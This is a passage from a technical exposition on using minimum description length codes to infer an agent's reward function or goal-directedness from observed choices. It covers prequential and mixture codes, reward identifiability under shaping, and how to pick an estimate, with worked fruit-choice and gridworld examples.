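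On the device side, each context (the cell ahead and the last move) has its own unknown probabilities for the four moves, and the mixture averages over their possible values with a uniform prior. If a context has come up m times and the triangle moved up j of those times, the probability of moving up next is (j + 1)/(m + 4). If a context comes up six times and always leads to the same move, encoding those moves therefore takes 4.43 nats, compared with 8.32 for listing them.

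The final step gives the agent and device mixtures equal prior probability and applies Bayes' rule. The difference between their code lengths, which the table gives in nats, is then the natural logarithm of the posterior odds.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
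| Indirect route to the blue balloon, 66 steps | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The odds favour a device by a few hundred million to one when the triangle runs in circles, and an agent by about 940 to one when it takes the straight path. The triangle still counts as an agent on the indirect route, although the shortest path takes only 36 steps.

On the random run, the posterior probability of a device is 0.92. But listing the 100 moves takes 138.63 nats, fewer than coding them with either mixture, so neither mixture captures any structure. The posterior is high because it compares only the two mixtures. An MDL criterion that also included plain listing would select plain listing here.

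In another run, the triangle heads for one balloon but turns towards the green one before it arrives. The device code takes 64.49 nats and the code for an agent with one fixed goal takes 92.14, so the triangle would count as a device. Orseau and colleagues therefore add a mixture over sequences of goals, in which the agent changes its goal after step t with probability 1/(t + 1). If the goal never changes, this adds at most ln(t + 1) nats. The agent code now takes 30.30 nats, and the triangle counts as an agent. For the same moves, the inference depends on whether the analyst's class of agents includes agents that change goals.

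### Arbitrary weights in the comparison

The equal weights depend on how many goals the analyst lists. Adding goals that don't predict the path reduces the weight of those that do. For the straight path to the magenta balloon, a list of almost 3,800 equally weighted goals would cancel the agent's advantage of 6.85 nats.

Goals could instead be weighted by their description length. In the general theory, the devices are all computable programs, and a device of length ℓ has weight 2^(−ℓ). Some of these programs contain a planner and a goal, so a device needs at most the planner's length in extra bits to imitate an agent. This limit helps prevent devices from being mistaken for agents, but it helps less if the prior also penalises long computations, because planning is slow. Agents are still not penalised for the computation their planning takes, so nearly everything may then look like an agent.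 To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving a goal u the weight 2^(−2ℓ(u)) instead of 2^(−ℓ(u)).

They offer the factor of 2 only as an example and don't derive it. For a goal that takes 10 bits to describe, the factor adds 6.93 nats, enough to reverse a result as clear as the one for the magenta balloon.

The uniform prior on ε also includes error rates near 1, which describe an agent that avoids its supposed goal. With two fruits, this makes "apple first" and "pear first" equally good explanations of the 64 apples, at 97.33 bits each. If ε can't exceed one half, "apple first" takes 96.34 bits and "pear first" about 105. With four moves the symmetry is not exact, but the goal of reaching the red balloon can still give a fairly short code for the moves of a triangle that reliably avoids it.

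For the run with changing goals, the closed form for ε didn't combine well with switching, so the experimenters used 50 equally spaced values from 0 to 1. They warn that this mixture may begin to degrade after a few hundred steps. Any grid of fixed spacing has this problem. If the true error rate is 0.01, the nearest values are 0, which makes any error impossible, and 1/49, which loses about a third of a nat per 100 steps for as long as the record continues. With the continuous prior, the regret grows only logarithmically.

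### Random rewards and random policies

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a related measure for a complete policy, which specifies an action in every state. They imagine two ways of producing the policy π. One draws a reward function at random and then finds an optimal or near-optimal policy for it. The other draws a policy uniformly from all possible policies. Goal-directedness is the ratio

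$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{random reward})}{P(\pi \mid \text{random policy})}.$$

The numerator is a mixture over rewards, so log₂ G is the number of bits the mixture saves over listing the policy's actions. Xu and Rivera explain that their measure becomes that of Orseau and colleagues if one weights the utility functions and replaces the uniform policies with a mixture of devices. They consider the device mixture more elegant than their own baseline.

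Since nobody can sum over all reward functions, they train a classifier to predict which of the two ways produced a policy. If both ways are equally common in the training data and the classifier's probability for "random reward" is q, the estimate of G is q/(1 − q). They also try sparse rewards, which are close to zero except on a random subset of transitions, as a simple substitute for description length.

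The saving depends on the environment. In worlds where every action has a definite result and the agent can always stay put, policies that stay put less often tended to score higher. In worlds with random transition probabilities, the optimal policies for 10,000 randomly drawn reward functions were spread roughly evenly, with the most common one appearing one to three times. If the spread were exactly even, G would be 1 for every policy, and encoding the policy through a reward would save nothing.

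### Predicting one choice at a time

Any code for a whole record can also encode one choice at a time. The probability of the record is the product of the probability of each choice given the earlier ones, so its code length is a sum of prediction losses:

$$L(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

Any rule that predicts the next choice from the earlier ones defines a code. Statisticians call these codes prequential, short for predictive sequential. After decoding each choice, the receiver updates the prediction in the same way as the sender and can then decode the next one.

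For the fruit, one such rule gives an apple probability (a + ½)/(m + 1) on the next choice if *a* of the first *m* choices were apples. Suppose the record begins with apple, apple, pear, apple, pear.

| Choice | Apples before it | Probability of this choice | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: apple | 0 of 0 | 0.5/1 = 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 2: apple | 1 of 1 | 1.5/2 = 0.750 | 0.42 |
| 3: pear | 2 of 2 | 0.5/3 = 0.167 | 2.58 |
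| 4: apple | 2 of 3 | 2.5/4 = 0.625 | 0.68 |
| 5: pear | 3 of 4 | 1.5/5 = 0.300 | 1.74 |

The total is 6.42 bits, the same as for the mixture with Jeffreys prior. Coding all 100 choices this way takes 97.92 bits, regardless of the order of apples and pears. Grünwald and Roos note that this exact match is special to simple classes like this one.

Without the added ½, the rule would predict a third apple with certainty after two apples, and the pear would have no codeword.

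After five choices, coding with indifference has taken only 5 bits, fewer than coding with the preference. If the agent keeps taking the apple 64% of the time, the two totals become equal after about 57 choices. A sender could avoid some of the early loss by starting with indifference and changing to the preference later. Grünwald and Roos describe such a code, the switch distribution, which averages over all possible times for the change. It works like the goal-switching mixture, but it switches between classes instead of goals.

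In other classes, the obvious sequential method is to fit the reward to the earlier choices and use it to predict the next one. This plug-in method can take more bits than a mixture if the choice rule has the wrong noise level. For one parameter, its expected regret grows as ½ log₂ n multiplied by the actual variance divided by the variance under the best-fitting member of the class. If an analyst assumes that thermostat settings have a standard deviation of one degree when the actual figure is two, the variance ratio is 4, so for 100 settings this term is 13.3 bits instead of 3.3. No method that always predicts with a single member of the class can avoid this penalty in general, but making each prediction slightly more spread out than the fitted member avoids it.

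### Rewards given by large networks

If a neural network defines the reward, its weights are hard to encode with the earlier methods. A two-part code requires rounding every weight, NML refitting the network to every possible record, and a mixture integrating over all possible weight values. A sequential code only requires training the network on successive portions of the actual record.

Recent papers use such codes for networks that predict labels or text directly, without a reward or a planner. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes the basic cycle, in which the sender encodes a label with the current network and updates the weights with a rule that the receiver also has. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists what the sender and receiver must share beforehand: the architecture, the initial weights, the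 optimizer and its settings, the inputs, and the division of the data into blocks. With these shared, the sender transmits no weights, because the receiver can repeat the training.

The blocks save computing time. As *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) points out, the exact code would require training a new model for every observation. For reward parameters, each training run would usually also require solving the decision process many times.

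However, large blocks can lengthen the code. Suppose the sender predicts the first 50 fruit choices at one half each and updates only once, before the other 50. If the agent always takes the apple, the record then takes 50.71 bits, compared with 4.15 if the sender updates after every choice. If 32 of the first 50 choices and 32 of the last 50 are apples, the record takes 97.14 bits, slightly fewer than with updating after every choice, because one half is a fairly good first guess for that agent.

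The training procedure and the order of the data are both part of the code, so the code length can change even when the class of rewards stays the same. In the fruit example, θ starts at 0, and each choice adds η(1 − p) to it for an apple or subtracts ηp for a pear, where p is the predicted probability of an apple and η is the learning rate. With η = 1, the five choices above take 5.86 bits in their original order and 5.34 bits if both pears come first. With η = 0.1 and the original order, they take 5.07 bits.

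The order of the data matters for large models too. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, cite evidence that language models learn English text better from left to right than in reverse. An agent's actions have a natural order in time, and an analyst who shuffles the training data uses a different code from one who keeps that order.

A sequential code can also be used to estimate how complex the trained network is. The estimate is the total prediction loss during training minus the final network's loss on the same data, which is the area between the learning curve and its final level. Yang and colleagues call this difference the regret. On the labelled image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the regret had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the gap between training and test error. Yang and colleagues also prove that the expected regret bounds the description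 length of the trained weights, but only for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly. A reward that leaves 94 bits of fruit choices unexplained does not fit its data nearly that well.

Finzi and colleagues consider the area under the learning curve a heuristic, since the difference between two upper bounds on code length need not be an upper bound itself. Their alternative, requential coding, encodes a training run in which a student network learns from synthetic data generated by a teacher network. The sender uses only about as many bits as it takes to correct the student's predictions towards the teacher's. This gives an explicit code for the student, and the student can then be used to encode the real data, as in a two-part code. The area was typically several times larger than the requential length, although the two usually ranked data sets similarly.

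An analyst who uses any of these codes to compare rewards has to fix the training procedure first. If they try 64 combinations of learning rate, architecture and block size on the same record and keep the shortest code, the sender must add 6 bits to identify the combination. The initial weights need the same care, because a network already trained on the agent's earlier behaviour contains information that the code length doesn't count.

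## Reward functions that predict the same behaviour

All the codes so far use a reward only to compute action probabilities. Two reward functions that give the same probabilities fit every possible record equally well, so observing more choices cannot distinguish them. Economists call this the identification problem. It affects crude and refined codes differently, because a crude code also encodes parameters that do not affect behaviour.

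### Changes that leave the predictions the same

The simplest way to change a reward function without changing the behaviour it predicts is to add the same number to every reward. An agent makes the same choice between an apple and a pear whether they are worth 0.575 and 0 or 5.575 and 5. In a problem that never ends, adding c to every reward adds c/(1 − β) to the value of every action, where β is the discount factor, so no choice changes. This fails if the agent can end the run. Suppose each step in a maze earns 0, leaving it earns 1, and β is 0.9. The agent leaves. If we add 2 to both rewards, leaving earns 3 but staying forever is worth 20, so the agent stays.

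Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the behaviour of a perfectly rational or ε-greedy agent, since both rules use only the order of the action values. Under softmax, doubling the fruit rewards raises the probability of an apple from 64% to 76%. Doubling σ as well brings it back to 64%, which is why the fruit example can fix σ at 1. Other changes that keep the order of the rewards can change even a perfectly rational agent's behaviour. At β = 0.9, a reward of 2 now and 2 on the next step is worth 3.8, more than a single reward of 3 now. Squaring the rewards changes these values to 7.6 and 9, so the agent switches to the single reward.

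Potential-based shaping is less obvious. The analyst picks a number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and adds

$$\beta\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The agent gains the discounted potential of a state on entering it and loses the same amount, equally discounted, on leaving. Everything cancels along the path except the potential of the first state, which is the same for every action.

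For example, an agent at a gate can turn left onto a path to an apple, or right onto a path to a pear. The apple is worth 1, the pear is worth 0, and β is 0.9. Turning left is therefore worth 0.9, and softmax with σ = 1 predicts a left turn 71% of the time. If the left path is given a potential of 10 and every other state 0, the agent gets 0.9 × 10 = 9 for turning left and 1 − 10 = −9 for taking the apple. Turning left is then worth 9 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.9, as before. The two rewards predict the same choices, even though the first describes an agent that wants apples and the second describes one that likes the left path and hates apples.

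Shaping preserves behaviour under perfect rationality, ε-greedy and softmax if final states have zero potential and the agent plans with the same β. It does not preserve the behaviour of a short-sighted agent that considers only the next reward, because that agent turns left for the 9. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) adds another change that preserves behaviour, for rewards that depend on chance outcomes. If an action yields an apple or a pear with equal probability, rewards of 3 and −2 have the same effect as 1 and 0, because both pairs average 0.5.

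| Change to the reward | Perfectly rational or ε-greedy | Softmax, σ fixed | Softmax, σ adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant (endless problem) | same choices | same choices | same choices |
| Multiply by a positive number | same choices | different choices | same if σ grows in proportion |
| Potential-based shaping | same choices | same choices | same choices |
| Redistribute reward over chance outcomes | same choices | same choices | same choices |

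For softmax with a known σ, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward r(s, a) that produces a given policy π:

$$r(s,a) = \sigma \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

The analyst can choose v freely, and each choice gives exactly one reward. With ten states and two actions per state, the reward has 20 numbers, the policy determines ten, and ten remain free. Setting v to zero gives the trivial reward equal to the log-probabilities. Adding a constant to r is the special case in which v changes by the same amount in every state.

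### Two rewards or one difference

An analyst who overlooks this freedom may give the apple and the pear a parameter each. At ½ log₂ n bits per parameter, the two take 6.64 bits, for a total of 100.91, so we infer indifference. Stating only the difference between the two rewards predicts the same probabilities for the same record but takes 3.32 bits, for a total of 97.59, so we infer a preference.

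An example grid shows where the extra bits go. Suppose each reward takes one of 16 values between −4 and 4, spaced half a unit apart. The sender needs eight bits to name one of the 256 pairs, but the pairs have only 31 different differences. Fifteen pairs have a difference of 0.5, and any of them gives a total of 102.36 bits. Replacing their fifteen codewords with one that has their combined probability, 15/256, reduces the codeword length to 4.09 bits and the total to 98.46.

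A Bayesian mixture automatically pools reward pairs that predict the same behaviour, because it adds up the probabilities from all pairs. Its code length stays the same in new coordinates only if the analyst converts the prior to those coordinates. Suppose the two rewards have independent normal priors, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their difference then has a standard deviation of about 1.41, and the record takes 97.16 bits whether the analyst averages over both rewards or over the difference. An analyst who instead gives the difference a standard deviation of 1 has changed the prior, and gets 96.79 bits.

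The normalised maximum likelihood (NML) code takes 97.99 bits whether the model uses a pair of rewards or only their difference. The lengths are equal because the best pair fits every record exactly as well as the best difference, and NML length depends only on the data and the model class, as *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (2017) notes.

Economists usually remove the redundancy before estimation. Rawat and Rust explain that economists often assume a known reward for one "anchor" action in each state, which leaves as many unknown rewards as there are free probabilities in the policy. This also fixes the parameter count for a crude code. But the assumption is "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards and still fits the behaviour perfectly. Some anchors are easier to defend, such as the one in a study of serialized fiction by Lee and colleagues (2026), where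 readers can stop at any time and the analysts set the reward for stopping to zero.

### The effective number of parameters

With a separate reward for each fruit, the Fisher information per choice is the matrix

$$p(1-p)\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Fisher information matrix I is singular, meaning its determinant is zero, because raising both rewards by the same amount doesn't affect the choices. Formulas that contain √|I| therefore stop working. The Jeffreys prior would be zero everywhere, and the large-sample formula gives a complexity of minus infinity. The best spacing in the redundant direction is infinite because one value is enough there. The term (k/2) log₂ n overstates the complexity because it allows for about √n distinguishable values in every direction, including this one.

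In simple cases, one can replace k with the rank of the matrix, which is the number of independent directions that affect behaviour. The rank is 1 for the two fruits. For a softmax reward with ten states and two actions per state, k is 20 but the rank is at most 10, so with 1,000 choices the penalty falls by at least 49.8 bits.

The rank isn't enough when the amount of redundancy differs from one reward to another. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* handles such classes with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models with redundant parameters. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings whose expected loss per observation is within ε nats of the smallest possible loss. For small ε,

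$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient, and m is its multiplicity. The paper constructs a two-part code that, compared with encoding the data using the true distribution, takes

$$\lambda \ln n - (m-1)\ln\ln n$$

extra nats, plus a term that stays bounded. In a regular class λ is k/2, so 2λ replaces k as the effective number of parameters. The proof requires that the true distribution belong to the class and that no outcome have a probability arbitrarily close to zero.

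Suppose each fruit's reward lies between −2 and 2, so the possible pairs of rewards fill a square with an area of 16. The pairs that lose at most half a nat over the 100 choices form a strip along the line where the difference is 0.575. The strip's area is about 1.43, so a codeword for it takes log₂(16/1.43) = 3.49 bits. With 10,000 choices, the strip is a tenth as wide and the codeword is 3.32 bits longer, which is half the 6.64 bits that two independent parameters would add. So λ is ½, and the effective number of parameters is 1.

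The analyst could also write the preference as a product, θ = uv, where u is how much the agent cares about sweetness and v is how much sweeter the apple seems. If the agent prefers apples, the values of u and v that fit lie along a curve, and 2λ is again 1. If the agent is indifferent, all values with u = 0 or v = 0 fit, and these form two crossing lines. λ is still ½, but m is now 2, which shortens the code by ln ln n nats, or about 2.2 bits at n = 100 if we ignore the bounded term. Similarly, when the outgoing weights of a unit in a neural network are zero, its incoming weights have no effect.

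The paper's code deliberately gives shorter codewords to behaviours that more parameter settings produce. This removes the excess code length, but the code still depends on how the analyst parameterised the class. Under NML, the product and the single difference have the same complexity, 3.72 bits, because they can predict the same behaviours.

*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) proposes an approximation to the mixture code length that also works for singular classes, even if they don't contain the true distribution. The approximation averages the code length of the data over parameter settings drawn from a posterior in which each observation counts 1/ln n as much as usual. For the fruits, this average exceeds the code length at the best fit by roughly 3.3 bits with either one parameter or two, if the prior is broad.

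For large networks, λ has to be estimated by sampling near the trained weights. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* tests this on the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion parameters. The estimates were linearly related to how finely the weights had to be stored, with R² = 0.98 for fits that excluded some training checkpoints. But the estimates were only in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, which the paper lists as a problem. They also change with the sampler's settings. Both are reasons not to use such an estimate directly as the penalty for a reward network.

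### Which equivalent reward a code selects

A two-part code must specify one particular reward. Equivalent rewards encode the actions equally well, so the code selects the one with the shortest description. In the gate example, using Rissanen's code for whole numbers with one bit for each sign, the apple's reward of 1 takes 2.52 bits and the shaped reward's 9 and −9 take 16.18 bits, not counting the bits needed to identify the non-zero entries. The code therefore selects the apple reward, but the difference of 13.66 bits comes entirely from the choice of description language. If the sender writes every entry with the same number of digits, both rewards take the same number of bits. A language with a short built-in instruction for the shaped reward would reverse the result.

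A refined code does not select either reward function. NML uses only the probabilities that the best-fitting rewards give to the records. In a mixture, if the apple reward function has nine times the prior weight of the shaped one, it still has nine times the weight after a million choices, because both give those choices the same probability.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the analyst wants to know. Skalse and colleagues consider a data source sufficient for a purpose if all the rewards it can't distinguish give the same answer. Either reward is enough to predict which way the agent turns at this gate, but an analyst who wants to give the agent something it likes needs to know which reward is right.

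### New environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish reward differences that affect behaviour in some environment from those that never do. They assume that the agent acts optimally and that each state has a reward. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) lead to the same behaviour in every environment because the second set is the first, shifted and rescaled. The analyst can avoid coding this redundancy by always rescaling rewards to run from 0 to 1. An experimenter can detect other differences by observing the agent in well-chosen environments. If the experimenter can set the transition probabilities freely, the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically.

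Suppose the reward depends on the state and the action, and someone swaps the two paths at the gate, so that turning right now leads to the apple. The apple-loving reward gives a right turn a probability of 71%, so encoding it takes 0.49 bits. Under the shaped reward, the agent still gets 9 for turning left and would get −9 for taking the apple, so encoding a right turn takes 24.7 bits. The difference for a single right turn is therefore larger than the 13.66 bits that came from the language.

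This doesn't work if the 9 belongs to entering the left path, whichever action leads there. The shaping terms then still cancel after the swap, and rearranging the paths won't help, but changing the discount factor will. With β = 0.5, turning left in the original layout is worth 0.5 under the apple-loving reward and 4.5 under the shaped one.

For rewards that depend on states and actions, Cao and colleagues prove that softmax policies under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the condition on the environments "value-distinguishing". *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the reward remains ambiguous if shaping it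 with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward. For example, replacing the pear with a plum wouldn't separate the two rewards at the gate, since the path to the apple stays the same.

### When the planner is unknown too

New environments help only if the analyst knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the case in which nothing is known about this mapping, the planner. Every reward can then be paired with a planner that produces the observed policy. A preference for short programs doesn't help, because degenerate pairs of planner and reward are among the shortest. They also argue that a reasonable account of a person is probably longer than the degenerate ones, since it has to specify the strength of each of the person's biases.

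Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses a second one. The agent may want to press the first button, and the switch overrides that preference. It may have always wanted to press the second, and the switch lets it do so. Or the switch may change what it wants. All three descriptions fit the agent's algorithm, even though we know that algorithm completely.

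A better parameter code can't distinguish these pairs, because they give the same policy and the same record. For example, −R with the reversed planner produces the same behaviour as R with the original planner in every environment. For the fruit choices, allowing a reversed softmax rule adds no new behaviours, so the NML complexity stays at 3.72 bits. A crude code needs one more bit to specify the rule, which adds the same length for both rules. According to an editor's note on Armstrong's post, the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and may not carry over to other simplicity measures. The sign problem still arises with any code that gives R and −R equal lengths, as a grid centred on zero does, and gives both planners equal lengths.

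A commenter on the post objects that simple observations rule out the strangest rewards. For example, someone who picks up a knife and makes a sandwich presumably didn't want to stab themselves. Armstrong replies that any particular reward is easy to exclude, but so many remain that excluding enough of them amounts to specifying the right one by hand. The knife example also assumes that people don't systematically act against their own wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because we can't derive them from observed behaviour alone.

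## Getting one reward function out of a code for a class

Even after an analyst merges all equivalent rewards, a refined code doesn't select a single one, so choosing one requires a further step. For 64 apples and 36 pears, the NML code favours a preference over indifference, but it doesn't determine how strong the preference is.

### Estimates for the fruit record

Grünwald describes three ways to get one reward function from the winning class: use the best fit within the class, the value stated by a well-designed two-part code, or a predictive estimate like the ones in sequential codes. Bayesians would use the mean or the mode (the highest point) of the posterior, which is the prior reweighted by how well each reward predicts the record. Minimum message length uses the Wallace–Freeman estimate. The table gives all of these on the θ scale for two records of 100 choices. The posterior rows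 use the Jeffreys prior.

| Estimate | 64 apples | 100 apples |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 0.575 | infinite |
| Posterior mean of θ | 0.575 | 6.57 |
| Posterior mean of the probability | 0.569 | 5.30 |
| Posterior mode, density over θ | 0.569 | 5.30 |
| Posterior mode, density over the probability | 0.582 | infinite |
| Wallace–Freeman, uniform prior on the probability | 0.569 | 5.30 |
| Nine-value grid | 0.71 | 4.87 |

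The choice of estimate hardly matters for 64 apples. Apart from the grid value, the estimates differ by much less than the standard error of 0.21, and their code lengths for the record agree to within 0.001 bits. The choice matters when the record is short or one-sided.

The best-fitting reward function is the natural summary of the record, since the NML code is designed to keep its code length as close as possible to the best fit's. But after 100 apples, the best fit describes an agent that would never take a pear, and 100 choices can't establish that. For complicated rewards, a search for the best fit may also stop at a local optimum. If the analyst intends to use whatever reward the search finds, Grünwald recommends also using the fits the search reaches in the NML sum. The complexity is then smaller, because a class with a poor search procedure fits fewer records well.

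The posterior mean of the probability is the mixture code's prediction for the next choice, 64.5/101 or 63.9% in the fruit example. It is a good estimate for forecasting. Grünwald and colleagues compared several estimates on six small public data sets, using a simple model to predict held-out records. Averaging over the parameters with the Jeffreys prior gave the lowest logarithmic loss on all six. The gap between this average and the other estimates was widest when little data was available. With a tenth of the data on types of glass, the loss was 12.14 for the average and 14.22 for the Wallace–Freeman estimate. When the task was only to name the most probable category, no method was clearly best.

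An average can be a misleading description, however. Suppose a triangle's moves so far fit two hypotheses equally well, one that its goal is the red balloon and the other that its goal is the blue balloon. The mean reward function then gives half a point for each balloon, so it describes an agent that is content with either, although neither hypothesis does. Grünwald adds that one can't use the posterior mean to compare different classes.

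The posterior mode has a different defect. It depends on the coordinates. A density is probability per unit of the parameter, and replacing θ with the probability of an apple stretches some units more than others. This moves the mode from 0.569 to 0.582 for the original record, and from 5.30 to infinity for the agent that always takes the apple.

The luckiness functions that made infinite complexities finite also give an estimate without this defect. Grünwald and Roos define the MDL estimate as the parameter that maximises

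$$P(x \mid \theta)\, v(\theta).$$

If v is a density, this is the formula for the posterior mode. But a luckiness function assigns weights to reward functions, not to units of the parameter, so the weights and the estimate stay the same when the analyst changes coordinates. For example, a bell curve over θ with centre 0 and standard deviation 1 gives an estimate of 0.55 in any coordinates. According to Grünwald and Roos, the consistency results for two-part estimators also hold for these estimates, so theory doesn't require rounding θ first.

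### A dispute about the Wallace–Freeman estimate

The Wallace–Freeman estimate maximises

$$\frac{P(x \mid \theta)\, h(\theta)}{\sqrt{I(\theta)}},$$

where h is the prior density and h/√I is proportional to the prior probability of the grid interval around θ. A change of coordinates multiplies h and √I by the same factor, which cancels. *Asymptotic theory and first-order bias of the Wallace–Freeman estimator* (2026) confirms that the Fisher term makes the estimate invariant, and shows that for large samples it agrees with the best fit to first order.

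*Mixtures of Bivariate von Mises Distributions* (2016), which applies the method to angles in proteins, explains that using the best fit amounts to treating the number of bits needed to state the parameters as constant. That number is constant under the Jeffreys prior, so the Wallace–Freeman estimate for 64 apples is 0.575.

Grünwald and colleagues object to the derivation because the original code gives a wide interval a shorter codeword than a narrow one with the same prior density, a preference they argue is avoidable. In their revised code, each codeword's length depends only on the number of listed values and the prior density at the stated value. The best single value is then the posterior mode. If the analyst looks for the best small region instead, the formula multiplies by √I where Wallace and Freeman divide by it. With a uniform prior on the probability of an apple, the three estimates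 are 0.569 (Wallace–Freeman), 0.575 (revised, point) and 0.582 (revised, region).

In the prediction tests, the region version did better than the original on nearly all the data sets. But both revisions lose the invariance. If the analyst converts the same prior to θ and repeats the calculation, the point version gives 0.563 and the region version 0.558, while the Wallace–Freeman estimate is still 0.569. The revised code also no longer gives each interval its prior probability, a property that someone who takes the prior seriously would want to keep.

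### Reporting a set of rewards

The grid value of 0.71 is better read as a label for a range of θ values than as a poor estimate. The sender uses it for every record with 59 to 75 apples, whose best fits run from 0.36 to 1.10. The width of that range shows how little we can learn about θ from 100 choices.

An analyst can report such a range without a grid. Every θ between about 0.33 and 0.82 encodes the choices in at most one bit more than the best fit. With the Jeffreys prior, 95% of the posterior lies between 0.17 and 0.99. Every reward in that wider range ranks the apple first, so a single value is enough for someone who only wants to know which fruit to offer. But the predicted share of apples varies from 54% to 73% across that range, so someone ordering fruit for the next thousand choices should see the whole range.

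For the agent that always takes the apple, it only makes sense to report a set of values, because all values above about 4.97 are within one bit of the best fit and none of them stands out. A set is also more accurate when the good rewards are far apart, as with the two balloons, or when the agent's choices leave some combination of parameters undetermined.

### Classes with one member

NML treats all members of a class equally, but the analyst chooses the class. The next table shows how the total code length for the fruit record changes as the class boundary moves closer to the observed frequency. The totals exclude the bits needed to name the class.

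| Class | Complexity in bits | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Any θ | 3.72 | 97.99 |
| θ at least 0 | 2.83 | 97.10 |
| θ between 0 and 1 | 1.5 | 95.8 |
| Only θ = 1 | 0 | 97.13 |
| Only θ = 0.5 | 0 | 94.36 |

If every reward function is its own class, all complexities are zero, as they were for copying rewards listed one by one. The class containing only θ = 0.575 is then selected solely because it fits best.

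Adding the length of the label turns this back into a two-part code. With sixteen one-member classes, from −7.5 to 7.5 in steps of 1, the total for θ = 0.5 is 98.36 bits, the same as for the crude code with those values. The labels for an infinite list of classes can't all have the same length, and Grünwald suggests using 2 log₂ k + 1 bits for the class in position k. The order of the list then affects which value we infer. If θ = 1 comes first and θ = 0.5 third, their totals are 98.13 and 98.53 bits, and we infer θ = 1, the stronger preference. If they swap places, the totals are 101.30 and 95.36 bits, and we infer θ = 0.5.

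The general form of refined MDL, as Grünwald states it, is a hybrid of two-part and one-part codes. The sender explicitly encodes the class, then uses a one-part code for everything inside it. The code should treat the classes as equally as possible, and likewise the members of each class. This determines how much the parameters add to the code length once the classes are chosen, but the analyst still has to choose the classes and any labels of unequal length.

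Putting all the classes into one large class and fitting everything at once doesn't avoid the question, because with constant weights the largest class would always fit at least as well as the others. Grünwald and Roos show that a single maximisation can both select a class and estimate its parameters, but only with suitable weights. To reproduce the NML comparison, each class's weight has to be its label probability divided by its NML sum.

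### Four fruits

Labels affect the result even when the classes look natural. Suppose someone offers an agent apples, pears, plums and figs, one fruit at a time and 100 times each, and the agent takes or refuses each fruit. Refusing earns 0, so the reward of each fruit can be measured against a fixed point. The analyst wants to know which fruits have a non-zero reward, and makes a class for each of the 16 subsets.

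A fruit's 100 choices take 100 bits to encode if its reward is fixed at zero, and the best-fit length plus 3.72 bits if the reward is a free parameter. *Granger Causal Inference in Multivariate Hawkes Processes by Minimum Message Length* (2023) makes a similar comparison for streams of events that may trigger one another. It marks each parameter as zero or non-zero and computes a Wallace–Freeman code length for each pattern.

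The simplest label code gives all 16 subsets 4 bits. Grünwald and Roos describe another for choosing variables in a regression, in which the sender first states how many are non-zero and then which ones. With m variables, of which k are non-zero, the label takes

$$\log_2(m+1) + \log_2\binom{m}{k}$$

bits.

| Fruits with non-zero reward | Subsets of this size | Label, all subsets equal | Label, size first |
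|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.32 |
| 1 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.32 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.00 | 4.91 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.32 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.32 |

One code treats all subsets equally, and the other treats all sizes equally. They give different results for the following records. The totals are in bits and include the label.

| Times taken (apple, pear, plum, fig) | Non-zero rewards | All subsets equal | Size first |
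|---|---|---|---|
| 63, 50, 50, 50 | none | 404.00 | 402.32 |
| 63, 50, 50, 50 | apple | 402.79 | 403.11 |
| 70, 70, 70, 60 | apple, pear, plum | 379.56 | 379.88 |
| 70, 70, 70, 60 | all four | 380.38 | 378.70 |

For the first record, equal labels select an apple reward of 0.53, and size-first labels select zero for every fruit. For the second, equal labels give the fig a reward of zero, and size-first labels give it 0.41. The size-first code favours having either no non-zero rewards or four, because there is only one way to have each, so it isn't always more cautious than equal labels.

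With equal labels, we infer that the agent likes a fruit only if it takes that fruit at least 62 times, whatever it does with the others. Under the size-first code, the threshold depends on whether the agent likes the other fruits. If it is indifferent to them, it has to take the apple 64 times, and including the preference then shortens the total description by less than 0.01 bits. If it clearly likes the other three, it only has to take the fig 58 times.

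With more features, the size-first code mostly favours short lists. Out of 20 features, naming three takes 14.55 bits and naming ten takes 21.89, while equal labels take 20 bits whichever features are named. Grünwald and Roos note that one can use such a code in the hope that a few features will already predict well, without having to believe that few features matter.

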